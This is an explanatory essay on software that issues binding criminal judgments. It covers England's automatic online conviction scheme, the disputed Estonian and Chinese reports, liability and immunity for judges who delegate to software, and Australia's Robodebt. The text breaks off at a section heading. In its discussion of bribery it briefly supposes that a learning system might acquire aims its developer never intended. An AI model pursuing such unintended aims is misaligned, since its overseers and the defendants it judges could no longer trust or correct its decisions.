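# Keeping automated judges under legal control in criminal justice

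## What an automated judge is, and how far courts have gone

An automated judge, or robojudge, is a software system whose output is itself a binding legal decision, such as a conviction, a bail order or a sentence in a criminal case. The definition depends on legal effect and not on how capable the software is, so even a crude program qualifies if its output is a conviction and no human has decided the case. Software that only advises a judge, who then makes up her own mind, does not qualify.

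Automated judges are attractive mostly because human courts are slow and expensive, though supporters also hope that software would treat like cases alike. The difficulty is keeping automated judges under legal control. Legal systems have developed methods over centuries for holding judges to the law, but nearly all of these methods assume that a judge is a person who can fear dismissal, read a new statute or learn from a higher court's correction. Whether they work on software depends first on how much of the decision the software makes.

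### Four degrees of automation

In its most limited role, software gives the judge information, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which the judge weighs when deciding on bail. Software might also turn a judge's notes into written reasons for a sentence, which the judge then edits and signs. Both uses are decision support, because the judge still makes the decision.

At a higher level of automation, software decides subject to human approval. For example, a program might find a speeding driver guilty and set a fine, but the order has no force until a human judge adopts it. Without that requirement, the software decides alone. The driver owes the fine as soon as the program has run, and a human judge looks at the case only if somebody asks.

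Human approval is hard to classify because a person formally makes the decision but may do little more than click. The single justice procedure of England and Wales, a fast-track process for minor offences, suggests how little a human decision can involve even without software making it. *Industrial-scale prosecution?* (Gibbs, 2025), a report for the charity Transform Justice, describes a magistrate sitting alone at a computer and working through a spreadsheet of up to a hundred cases in a day. No program decides those cases. But if a program filled in the verdicts and the magistrate only had to confirm each one, each would still legally count as a human decision, and an observer would struggle to say what the magistrate had added.

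### The word "robojudge"

The physicist Max Tegmark used the word "robojudge" in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), though he may not have coined it. In Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, Dan Falk quotes Tegmark's hopeful argument that robojudges might one day be more efficient and fairer, "by virtue of being unbiased, competent, and transparent". Tegmark also had doubts about each of these qualities. Software can absorb prejudice from its training data, and as the technology advances, it gets harder to find out why a system produced a particular output.

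Lawyers took up the word. Joshua P. Davis, in *Robojudges*, asks whether anyone can build a robojudiciary and whether anyone should, since the change would affect democratic self-government. Morrison, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, a 2020 law-journal article, gives the definition closest to the one used here: a machine that takes in the facts of a case and produces a binding legal result. She adds that the government installs the algorithms, and therefore asks who has the legal authority to program such a machine in an American court, and whether the country would in effect be replacing its judges with computer programmers.

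### Automatic online conviction in England and Wales

Parliament has already written one very modest automated judge into English law. The plan dates from the Ministry of Justice's *Transforming our justice system* (2017), the government's response to a public consultation. Ministers wanted to begin with three offences, which the Legal Education Foundation lists as failing to produce a ticket on a train, failing to produce one on a tram, and fishing with an unlicensed rod and line. If the experiment went well, they would extend it to certain road offences, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MoJ to press ahead with online conviction plans*. The bill containing the plan fell at the 2017 general election, as the law-reform charity JUSTICE noted in *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure HoL Second Reading* (2022). The government later revived the plan, which became section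 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, names an offence in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Only a summary offence (the least serious class, which magistrates try) can go on the list, and only if it carries no prison sentence.
2. The prosecutor serves a written charge and a single justice procedure notice on the accused, who must be an adult or a company.
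3. The accused receives an electronic offer of automatic conviction. Accepting it does three things at once: it enters a guilty plea, agrees to the conviction and agrees to the penalty.
4. The acceptance itself produces the conviction. No magistrate sees the case.
5. The offender owes a fine and a surcharge in amounts that regulations fix in advance. For some driving offences penalty points follow as well.
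6. The offender receives a notice of conviction and penalty and has 28 days to pay.

The law then treats the result as a conviction by the magistrates' court named in the notice.

The penalty is less fixed than its name suggests. The prosecutor, though a party to the case, would set part of the order, namely any compensation, up to a ceiling, and the prosecution costs, for which the section contains no ceiling. The 2017 plan had promised a standardised amount. The costs could matter more than the fine. Under the existing single justice procedure, Gibbs found, a passenger without a valid ticket on Transport for London's network might face a £200 fine and £250 in prosecution costs over a fare of £6.70, while the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) asks for £85 in costs.

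Human magistrates can review an automatic conviction afterwards. They may set it aside if it appears unjust, and may replace an unjust penalty with any sentence they could have passed on an early guilty plea. The offender or the prosecutor can ask for this, or the court can act on its own initiative. A single magistrate can grant a request to set a conviction aside, but one who is inclined to refuse must pass it to a fuller bench and let the parties attend. Schedule 2 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* removes the offender's ordinary appeal to the Crown Court against an automatic conviction and its standard penalty, and leaves an appeal only against a sentence that magistrates have substituted.

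Section 3 has been in force since 7 November 2023, under *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023*. In July 2025 Gibbs reported that the government had not put the procedure it authorises into practice and had given no official reason. She suspects that the lack of safeguards for defendants may have worried ministers.

#### Does it count as a judge?

The Ministry of Justice said that the process was entirely voluntary and that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", Legal Futures reports in *Computer says ‘guilty’*. This assurance has some merit, because the software weighs no evidence. The plea settles guilt, and ministers and Parliament set the fine before any case begins. An accused person who wants a magistrate can decline the offer.

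But the outcome is a criminal conviction with the same standing as any other from a magistrates' court, and no human decided to convict the defendant. The scheme therefore counts as an automated judge if the term is defined by legal effect, even though the software does little. That also makes it useful for showing what a magistrate contributes to a case that seems to need no judging.

Magistrates in the single justice procedure decide on conviction and sentence with the help of legal advisers, according to the government page *Train company prosecutions*, and they sometimes use that freedom to show mercy. Early in 2026 a magistrate in Derby convicted a 77-year-old man with severe dementia who had failed to insure a car he no longer drove, but she imposed a conditional discharge instead of a fine, as The Independent reported in *Pensioner with dementia convicted over unpaid car insurance*.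 A magistrate in Lincoln was more lenient with an 86-year-old with Parkinson's disease whose daughter had missed a £20 car-tax renewal. IBTimes UK's *Outrage as 86-Year-Old With Parkinson's Convicted Over Unpaid DVLA Car Tax* reports an absolute discharge and £3.34 in compensation. It also reports that the magistrate handled 60 other car-tax cases that day, so she had little time to deliberate. Discharges make up about 1% of single justice sentences, by Gibbs's figures. Automatic conviction would not allow for a discharge, and the online form would have no space to mention dementia. The regulations may vary the fine with the circumstances of the offence, but they have no provision for varying it with the offender's means.

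A magistrate may also notice that a guilty plea looks wrong. People plead guilty to offences they have a defence to, sometimes because an official source misled them. Gibbs found that for more than two years Transport for London told passengers on its website that intention was irrelevant to all its ticketing offences, although a passenger without a bus ticket can plead a reasonable excuse. The person pleading may also not be the defendant. Gibbs points out that anyone who picks up the envelope can answer a single justice notice in the defendant's name, with only a tick-box to stop them. Under section 3, a notification that purports to come from the accused counts as coming from the accused, so a guilty plea by someone else would lead straight to a conviction, which the victim would have to get set aside later.

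None of this need affect many people at first, because automatic conviction reaches only defendants who reply and plead guilty to a listed offence. Prosecutors brought 780,383 cases under the single justice procedure in 2024, but defendants enter no plea in 73% of them. At that rate, only around 210,000 people a year reply, across more than a hundred offences. Automatic conviction would not address the procedure's largest problem, which is that most defendants don't reply.

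#### Traffic cases

Motoring offences such as speeding and driving without a current roadworthiness certificate make up much of the single justice caseload, and in these cases automation has advanced at the prosecution stage rather than at conviction. Many prosecutions begin when someone fails to pay a fixed penalty. The enforcement department then sends out a prosecution notice, and Gibbs reports that in many cases nobody reviews the decision to charge or asks whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A magistrate is then the first person to exercise any judgement about the case. If automatic conviction were extended to road offences, as ministers suggested in 2017, a driver might be convicted without anyone having looked at the file. Gibbs compares the experience to paying a parking penalty online, although a parking penalty does not result in a criminal conviction.

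### Estonia and China

The best-known report of a country with a robot judge concerns Estonia, and the Estonian Ministry of Justice has denied it. In March 2019 the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated a story from the magazine Wired that the ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a robot judge for small claims. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the Wired article misleading and denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". *Robot judge*, from the law firm Ellex, summarises an article by the lawyer Karl Joonas Kendla, who also says that Estonia has no AI judges in use and that its principle of a "monopoly of justice" reserves judicial decisions to human judges.

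The denial is a little narrower than its title. The statement also sets out a plan to automate the order for payment, a simple civil procedure with few steps that handles about half of Estonia's civil cases. Court officials run it today with software that already generates all the documents, and the ministry thought the procedure could become autonomous. Estonia would then, much like England, be automating routine work that requires little weighing of evidence, although the Estonian plan concerns debts. The machine-learning projects the ministry had under way in 2022 were for transcribing hearings and removing names from published judgments.

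The evidence for China is thinner. Morrison says that China already has a robojudge, but her footnote cites a lecture that a professor gave at her law school in January 2020, and she names no court, statute or case. A machine that hears a contested criminal trial and convicts on the evidence would go much further than anything in the English scheme, and neither of these reports gives good reason to think that Estonia or China has one.

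### Three kinds of software

An automated judge could be any of three quite different kinds of program, and the kind matters a great deal for legal control.

Coded rules are instructions that a programmer writes out one by one. For example, if the charge is fishing without a licence and the plea is guilty, the program enters a conviction and a specified fine. The English scheme needs only rules of this kind. A lawyer can check each rule against the regulations, and a programmer changes the rule when the regulations change. But a mistake in a rule is a systematic error, repeated in every case with the same features until somebody finds it.

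Statistical risk scores come from past cases. The developer collects records of earlier defendants, notes which of them reoffended, and has a computer find the weights that best fit the pattern. A common form adds up a total *s* from the defendant's characteristics and converts it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* starts at −2 and rises by 0.4 for each previous conviction and by 0.8 if the defendant is under 25. A 23-year-old with two convictions gets *s* = −0.4 and a probability of about 40%. A 40-year-old with the same record gets *s* = −1.2 and about 23%. If the rule is to refuse bail above 30%, only the younger defendant goes to jail.

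That result depends on the 30% line and the weights, which the law can't change in the same way. The line is a policy choice that a legislature could change directly. The weights came from the data, and no statute alters them until someone refits the model or overrides it. They may also reproduce an injustice that nobody wrote into the formula. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, arrest records will overstate that group's offending, and so will a score fitted to those records. Falk mentions a 2016 study which found that software for predicting reoffending was biased against African-Americans. Reading the formula will not usually reveal such a fault, so an inspector has to compare the scores with what defendants of different groups went on to do.

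Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. They can process a case file and produce something that looks like a judgment. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule of law, so there is no line for a lawyer to check or a programmer to correct. Giving a model a new statute to read is far easier than recoding a rule book, but it does not guarantee that the output will follow the statute in every case. The output may change if someone rewords the facts, or even if the same file is entered twice. The model can generate reasons on request, but these are also predicted text and may not describe how it reached the result. Tegmark asked whether a convicted defendant deserves a better explanation than "We trained the system on lots of data, and this is what it decided". A language model's explanation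 would be much more polished, but not necessarily more accurate. For now, the practical controls are further training, careful instructions and testing on large numbers of cases.

Real systems can mix all three. A language model might extract the facts from a police report, a risk score might rate the defendant, and a coded rule might turn the rating into a bail order. To correct a bad order, a court would first have to find out which part had produced it.

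### How the law controls human judges

Five controls keep human judges within the law, and each must apply in some form to software if an automated judge is to be under the law too.

- Punishment and removal: a judge who takes bribes can go to prison, and one guilty of serious misconduct can lose office.
- Appeal: a higher court can overturn a judge's decision, and its ruling guides the judge in later cases.
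- Legislation: a parliament can change the law that judges have to apply.
- Ownership and execution: the state owns the courtrooms and pays the staff, while police, bailiffs and prison officers carry out the orders.
- Acceptance of the law: most judges regard the law as binding on them and would apply it even if nobody were checking.

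## What punishment, discipline and removal can do against a machine

Threats of punishment, discipline and removal work on human judges because a judge has things she would hate to lose. Prison would take away her liberty, and dismissal would take away her salary and office. A public reprimand would damage her standing with colleagues and lawyers. An automated judge has no liberty, salary or standing to lose, so these threats can only work on people.

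### What a human judge stands to lose

A judge who takes a bribe faces the ordinary criminal law, while disciplinary bodies handle lesser wrongs. Every American state has such a body to consider complaints of misconduct and disabilities that affect a judge's work, according to the *Reuters Report on State Judicial Discipline*, a commentary from IAALS, a court-reform institute at the University of Denver. Federal judges with life tenure are harder to remove, because only Congress can do it, through impeachment. Other judges can remove magistrate and bankruptcy judges, who make up a sizable part of the federal judiciary.

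Few complaints against judges lead to any penalty. California's Commission on Judicial Performance considered about 1,800 in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It closed 1,683 without an inquiry and another 69 after one, according to its *Active & Former Judges*. The Daily Journal's *Judicial watchdog signals tougher stance as retirements no longer shield judges* (2026) reports that the commission publicly disciplined 13 judges that year, censuring three and admonishing ten. Removal is rarer still. Voice of OC, a news site in Orange County, counted four removals statewide from 2014 to 2024.

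Many of the Californian complaints alleged a legal error that involved no misconduct, or expressed dissatisfaction with a decision. Similarly, the vast majority of the 473 complaints that Colorado's commission received in 2025 concerned rulings, which a litigant must usually challenge on appeal. The commission took only 31 complaints past an initial screening (Colorado Politics, *Judicial discipline commission reports increased transparency, increased submissions*, 2026). Disciplinary bodies therefore deal mainly with judges' conduct and leave most legal errors to higher courts.

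The widest count comes from the news agency Reuters, which reviewed 1,509 cases from 2008 to 2019 in which state or local judges resigned, retired or received public discipline after accusations of misconduct. It also reviewed 3,613 cases from 2008 to 2018 in which states disciplined judges but kept their names secret. Nine out of ten judges eventually returned to the bench, according to The Week's *Investigation reveals thousands of U.S. judges accused of misconduct*. Reuters called its work the first comprehensive accounting of judicial misconduct in the United States (reposted by the National Association of Women Judges, 2020).

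IAALS disputes the word "comprehensive". Reuters gave no total number of complaints to compare its cases with, and California, New York and Texas alone received more than 5,000 in one recent year. The nine in ten probably include judges whose breaches were minor, such as an unintended conflict of interest, and nobody would expect them to be dismissed. Still, IAALS calls the cases that Reuters highlighted appalling and says many of the penalties were too light.

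It is hard to tell from such figures whether discipline works. The threat may be so effective that few judges misbehave, or victims may be afraid to complain and the commissions too lenient. Either way, it would be a mistake to compare automated judges with an imaginary human judiciary in which every wrong leads to dismissal.

### The same sanctions applied to software

Prison cannot punish a program. The police could seize the server it runs on, but a copy would run just as well elsewhere. Someone else would have to pay any fine. A reprimand might hurt the developer, who has other courts to sell to, but it would not hurt the program.

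Removal works on software because it doesn't depend on the software minding. Once a ministry withdraws a program, the program can't convict anyone. But when a human judge leaves, colleagues take over her cases. An automated judge is one program running in many courts, so removing it affects all of them at once. A ministry that had let its magistrates go would then have nobody to hear the cases, and would be tempted to keep faulty software running. Removal is also a poor deterrent, because the next program on the market won't learn from the last one's removal in any sense that matters.

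Much of what disciplinary bodies punish has no counterpart in software. The Reuters cases that IAALS mentions include a judge who had sex in his chambers and another who berated victims of domestic violence. Software will not do the first, and a developer can test it for abusive language before a court uses it. Its typical fault is systematic error, but a disciplinary body would normally reject a complaint about wrong decisions as a matter for appeal.

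A machine without self-interest needs no deterrent against taking bribes, as a defender of automated judges could point out. Judges face prison for bribery because they like money, and a program has no use for it. But someone who would have bribed a judge can bribe an engineer instead, and an engineer may be able to alter the outcome of thousands of cases. A lack of self-interest also doesn't prevent mistakes or bias, which need no motive. The assumption that a machine has no self-interest is safest for coded rules. A system that has learned by trial and error might have picked up aims that its developer never intended, though staying out of prison is unlikely to be one of them.

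Many people would like to punish machines anyway. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 US residents stories in which an AI program, a robot or a human did harm in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Respondents tended to doubt that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the desire for retribution, but they thought it could learn from what it had done wrong. None of the stories took place in a court, where people might be angrier, or might direct their anger at the ministry. Their view that a machine can learn is sensible, but a developer who retrains a model after a scandal is repairing it, and there is no reason to call the repair a punishment.

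If sanctions can't work on the software itself, somebody has to decide which of the people involved should answer for its decisions. In a court where a human still signs the orders, the obvious candidate is the judge who let the software decide.

### Phillips v. Parlade

A federal court in Nevada has considered whether a litigant can sue such a judge. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California who represented himself, had a divorce case before Judge Mari Parlade in a Nevada family court. Yona recounts in *No Can Sue* that Parlade denied five of his motions in a single document. She denied them as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said his motions did include the phrase, but not in capitals. He inferred that Parlade had relied entirely on AI, that the AI had missed his version of the heading, and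 that she had never checked the result.

The inference is weak because a judge, or a clerk skimming for a heading, could make the same mistake. Phillips nevertheless sued Parlade personally, claiming that she had violated his Fourteenth Amendment right to a fair tribunal.

His main obstacle was judicial immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a judge for damages over her judicial acts. The rule protects even a judge who acts maliciously or exceeds her authority. Phillips claimed both of its exceptions, which cover acts that are not judicial in nature and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. He argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act, and that a judge who had delegated all of her decision-making had acted without jurisdiction.

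In August 2025 Magistrate Judge Nancy Koppe recommended that the court dismiss the suit. In a separate order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), she noted that Phillips had brought at least ten federal cases over state court matters and had won none of them. She told him to explain why the court should not restrict his future suits.

On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so Phillips cannot bring the same claim again. Law professor Eugene Volokh quotes her reasoning in *Reason*. Courts ask four questions to decide whether an act is judicial.

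1. Is the act a normal function of a judge?
2. Did the events occur in the judge's chambers?
3. Did the controversy centre on a case pending before the judge?
4. Did the events arise from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity?

Navarro found that the ruling was a judicial act because issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, the controversy centred on Phillips's own pending case, and nobody had alleged that anything happened outside chambers. Phillips had also cited no authority for the claim that Parlade lacked jurisdiction.

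None of the four questions concerns who or what did the thinking. On this reasoning, a judge who signs whatever a program produces is as immune as one who spends a week on the file. So damages cannot deter a judge from handing her work to software, at least in an American federal court that follows Navarro.

Navarro asked only whether Phillips could sue if the allegation were true, and did not test whether it was. Berman remarks in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade relied on AI. Navarro also did not decide whether a judge may lawfully delegate a ruling to AI, or whether such a ruling would stand. Volokh says a litigant can still raise these objections on appeal, in a petition for a writ of mandamus (an order from a higher court telling a judge to do her duty) or in a disciplinary complaint.

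The case also leaves open what happens when no human judge is involved. The developer of an automated judge might claim a judge's immunity on the ground that its software performs a judicial function. If a court agreed, the victim of a faulty program could not sue the developer either. A legislature that authorises automated judges should decide in advance whether developers have this immunity.

### The responsibility gap

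A responsibility gap arises when a machine's decision wrongs someone and no person can fairly be held responsible. Lima and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 paper by Matthias. It rests on the ordinary view that people are to blame only for what they could have foreseen and controlled. Software that learns from data makes both conditions harder to meet, because its developer cannot foresee every output and the court that uses it may not understand it at all. When several companies supply the parts, it is also hard to tell whose part went wrong. The philosopher Danaher describes a related "retribution gap", in which people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, but the machine that caused the harm cannot deserve it.

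Other scholars think the problem is exaggerated. Johnson argues that responsibility gaps arise only if designers choose to allow them, and that designers should take responsibility in advance. Sætra argues that people are responsible for a system precisely because they deployed it without understanding or controlling it. His reply is particularly strong in criminal justice, where a ministry deliberately chooses which offences the software will judge, signs the contract and decides how much testing to pay for. The law can make the ministry compensate everyone its software wrongly jails, even if no one was careless, and prosecutors can charge an official who hides a known defect.

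Liability of this kind closes the gap in compensation and restores deterrence by targeting people who can be deterred. It still leaves no one to blame when everyone involved took reasonable care. The same gap exists in human courts, where a judge who makes an honest mistake goes unpunished and the person she wrongly convicted may get an apology and some money. The gap would be worse with machines only if people accepted less from the software's owners than they do now from the state, or if the law shifted the blame to a human judge who had approved the output and could not have spotted the fault.

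Making developers pay damages could also distort their software's decisions. One purpose of judicial immunity is to let judges decide without fear of being sued by the losing party. A developer without immunity will try hardest to avoid the mistakes that cost it money. If the program releases a defendant who then commits a murder, the victim's family may sue, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved perfectly if released. The developer therefore has a reason to tune the software towards detention. A legislature could reduce this danger by making developers liable for poor testing and concealed defects instead of the outcomes of individual cases.

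#### Liability shields

Some scholars would make the machine itself liable. Lima and colleagues discuss a 2017 proposal in the European Union to give autonomous systems their own legal status so that they could compensate for the damage they cause. Supporters note that the law already treats companies as legal persons, and argue that holding machines liable would make the legal system more coherent. AI and robotics experts denounced the idea in an open letter.

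The main danger is that the machine's liability would replace its makers' liability. Frank Pasquale, writing for Jotwell in 2019, cites a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that corporations could use "robots as liability shields". Suppose a statute makes an automated judge the only party liable for its errors. A man it wrongly jailed sues it and wins, but he collects little or nothing because the program owns nothing, or only what its developer put in its account. The developer keeps its profits, and the ministry can say that the responsible party has lost in court.

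The comparison with companies does not solve the problem, because the threat of damages against a company still reaches people. When the company pays, its shareholders lose money and its directors may lose their jobs. Compulsory insurance or a fund that developers had to pay into could compensate victims of an automated judge just as well, but a legislature could create either without making the software a legal person. Personhood would not improve victims' protection and could reduce it.

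### Greco on judges who cannot answer for their judgments

Luís Greco, a Brazilian criminal law scholar influential in Germany, thinks that no arrangement of liability could make automated judges acceptable. In *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, he gives a reluctant "yes" to whether robot judges are possible and a strict "no" to whether they would be permissible.

According to Florio (2024), in *Predictive Justice in Criminal Matters*, Greco accepts that a machine might decide cases well. He also doubts that constitutions rule out machine judges, because the people who wrote them could not have considered the question, and lawyers who say that "judge" must mean a human being usually give no reason. He objects that to judge is to use power over another person, and that whoever holds such power must take responsibility for using it.

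Greco uses "responsibility" to mean more than liability to punishment. A judge must also be able to look at the people affected by her decision, talk with them and understand what it will do to them, which she can do because she is as mortal and vulnerable as they are. Greco argues that a machine can only imitate concern, since it cannot understand what it is to spend irretrievable years in prison, and anything with a backup copy has no reason to fear for its own existence.

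Greco rejects several people who might take responsibility in the machine's place. Teams write complex programs, so probably no single programmer understands the whole. Anyone who did would in effect judge every case in the country, which would be far too much power for one person. Defendants cannot supply the missing responsibility by agreeing to an automated trial. Greco admits that someone from an oppressed minority may reasonably prefer a machine to a prejudiced judge, but he thinks that this consent is extorted by prejudice and that a robot judge could at best be an emergency measure. Well-designed institutions are not enough either, because the state's own authority derives from responsible individuals.

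Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson reach a similar view through an argument about democracy, in an article that Pasquale reviews. They argue for "role-reversibility", the principle that those who judge should be open to judgment themselves, under the same laws and procedures. A juror can think that she might have been the defendant. They would keep this requirement even if it did not make judgments more accurate, because they think citizens in a democracy are collectively responsible for judgment.

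Greco's argument about responsibility concerns a relationship between two people, the judge and the defendant, which developer liability cannot replace. If responsibility meant exposure to sanctions, his argument would be easy to dismiss, because human judges would also do badly by that standard. Commissions rarely remove them, and judicial immunity protects even malicious judges from damages. But human courts often fail to provide the relationship Greco describes. A magistrate in the single justice procedure never meets the defendants. Greco could reply that this is a reason to reform the procedure, and he does criticise human judges who dispose of cases in bulk at the click of a computer. His argument is much more persuasive for a long prison sentence after a contested trial than for a fine over a train ticket, where few defendants would want to meet the judge.

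Florio, who sides with Greco, contrasts him with the Argentine professor Daniel Pastor. Pastor cares about whether a court resolves the dispute correctly and by proper procedure. He says that human justice has been discretionary and capricious since the trial of Socrates, and that lawyers defend it largely out of habit. He isn't troubled that a machine can't interpret the law, because he would have statutes written in algorithmic form so that nobody had to interpret them. On Pastor's view, a judge's vulnerability contributes nothing to justice. But his proposal depends on laws that require no interpretation, which are hard to write even for trivial offences. For example, bus passengers without a ticket have a "reasonable excuse" defence, and no list of excuses would ever be complete.

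### Hart on officials who accept the law

In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made officials' acceptance of the law part of his account of what a legal system is. Knowlton, in *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, explains that Hart distinguished two kinds of rules. Primary rules, such as the rule against murder, tell people what they must or must not do. Secondary rules determine which primary rules are valid law, how to change them and how to decide disputes under them.

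Officials must accept the secondary rules as common standards for their own work, an attitude Hart called the internal point of view. An official who has it treats the rule as a reason for acting and criticises herself and her colleagues for departing from it. Someone who only predicts what will happen to people who break the rule takes an external view. Such an observer can learn that drivers stop at red lights, but will miss that the red light is their reason for stopping.

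Knowlton argues that a computer can't take the internal point of view because it can't criticise itself. A learning system may adjust after a mistake, but somebody outside has to identify the mistake, and the system can't reflect on why it happened. A society whose officials were all computers would therefore have no legal system in Hart's sense. She considers the reply that the programmers could count as officials and accept the rules on the machine's behalf, but thinks this merely brings back the human officials the computers were supposed to replace.

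That reply may be enough for an automated judge, though. A ministry that automates fare cases still has a human parliament above it and could keep human appeal judges. Ehrenberg (2011), in *The Anarchist Official*, notes that Hart's requirement applies to key officials and not to petty ones. A program that convicts people for travelling without tickets can reasonably count as a petty official. Hart's theory would then limit how high in the legal system automation can go, and the trouble would begin if software took over the courts that decide what counts as valid law.

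Ehrenberg also questions whether even key officials need to accept the law. He imagines "anarchist" officials, who think the law gives people only prudential reasons to act, such as avoiding punishment. He argues that if a legal system could keep working with such people in its key posts, theories like Hart's need amending. This claim is conditional, and an anarchist is only a rough model for a machine, since she at least understands the law she rejects. But if a legal system can work without its officials accepting the law, we cannot conclude that a computer's decisions are not law just because it does not accept the law.

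In Hart's theory, an official may accept the rules for selfish reasons, such as wanting to keep her job, but obeying from fear of reprisal does not count as acceptance. Ehrenberg discusses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's "net of fear", a government in which officials obey only because each is afraid of what the others will do. Hart could answer that this would be a government but not a legal system, and would differ from a gunman's threats only in scale. So even if someone found a way to frighten an automated judge, it would still lack the acceptance Hart requires.

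Acceptance also has practical uses. A judge who accepts the law as binding may refuse a minister's request for an illegal conviction, whereas a program will convict whomever its operator configures it to convict, unless its designers have built it to reject unlawful orders. Acceptance also matters when the rules give no clear answer. Ehrenberg illustrates this in a footnote about a game of tennis under threat. A frightened umpire can apply the rules in easy cases, but in a hard case the threat "decide correctly or else" doesn't help the umpire work out the correct decision.

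Software that turns a guilty plea into a fixed fine only has to make easy decisions, and it can make them without accepting anything. The decision is harder when a passenger says that the ticket machine was broken. Somebody has to judge whether that was a reasonable excuse, and threatening the software or its makers will not settle the question.

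## Appeal to a human court, and why one reversal may not correct the system

When a higher court overturns a judge's decision, the judge seldom repeats the mistake in every later case, so an appeal can improve decisions that nobody appealed. With an automated judge, this depends on whether anyone has to change the software after a defendant wins.

### What a reversal does

Suppose a bus passenger can't buy a ticket because the ticket machine is broken, and a judge convicts the passenger of travelling without one. A higher court then rules that the broken machine was a reasonable excuse and overturns the conviction. If the higher court's rulings count as precedent, lower courts must accept the same excuse from then on. The judge also learns from the reversal and will probably ask the next passenger whether the machine was working.

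If software had convicted the passenger, the higher court could still reverse the conviction, because a court can replace a decision whether a person or a program made it. The other effects are less certain. A precedent binds people, so the program could go on convicting passengers the next morning without anyone disobeying the higher court, unless the law obliged a particular official to change the program. The program also wouldn't learn from the judgment unless someone gave it the judgment as input.

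The work needed to correct a fault depends on the kind of software. With coded rules, a programmer adds a question about the ticket machine, which corrects the fault in every court on the same day, faster than any human judiciary could. A statistical risk score is harder to correct because it is based on records of whether people reoffended, and a ruling that one defendant should have had bail is not such a record. Even if the developer added the case to the data, one record among 100,000 would barely change the weights. With a language model, someone has to add the ruling to the instructions and then test whether the model accepts the new excuse without also excusing passengers who simply didn't pay.

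Appeal courts also often send a case back instead of deciding it themselves. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), Australian courts typically check only whether a government decision was lawful, and return an unlawful one to the original decision-maker. A human can reconsider the case in light of the ruling, but an unchanged program of coded rules would produce the same result from the same file, and a language model might produce a different one for no good reason. A court that overturns an automated decision should therefore send the case to a human, or make sure someone corrects the software before it reprocesses the case.

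### Robodebt

The best evidence of what can go wrong is Australia's Robodebt scheme. It concerned welfare debts, not crimes, and no court ran it. Human tribunal members repeatedly rejected its automated method, but the government was under no effective pressure to change it.

The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and went online in September 2016. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by an Australian judge, describes how it worked. The department took the income that a person's employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period of employment. It then compared the average with the income the person had declared each fortnight when claiming benefits.

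A hypothetical student earns $13,000 between January and June and nothing from July to December, when she claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. If her employer's record covers the whole year, averaging gives her $500 in each of 26 fortnights. The program counts this as $500 of undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits, and sends her a request to explain. If a recipient didn't reply, or the department rejected the explanation, the department raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee". In most cases no human took part. Under the earlier system, a compliance officer examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for more information.

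The law required the department to use the income a person had actually received each fortnight, except in very rare circumstances. The department's own lawyers had advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

#### The tribunal's rulings

People could challenge a debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that reconsidered government decisions and could replace them. Its first tier sat in private, normally with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an answer in Parliament, the minister Shorten said that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of his five decisions that the scheme was unlawful on 8 March 2017.

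Carney had invited the department to the hearing and required it to answer specific questions of law. Kyrou recounts that the department stayed away and sent written submissions that skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. It then decided it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling, but did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

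From 2016 to 2022, the first tier made 431 decisions (424 according to Shorten) that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances. Because some members accepted averaging, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the others, in the words of the official inquiry quoted in The Canberra Times article *Like reading your own obituary*.

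The department may reasonably have wanted a higher authority to settle the conflicting rulings, but it should then have appealed to the tribunal's second tier. It seems to have avoided this partly because the second tier usually published its decisions. In May 2018 the department was advised internally against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

Some of the failure was less deliberate. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the official who managed the department's appeals branch admitted she had not read the key 2017 decision, and said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The head of the department had a statutory duty to consider relevant tribunal decisions but, Kyrou notes, never heard of the adverse ones. Carney's ruling corrected one debt, but the software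 kept raising others.

#### What the delay cost

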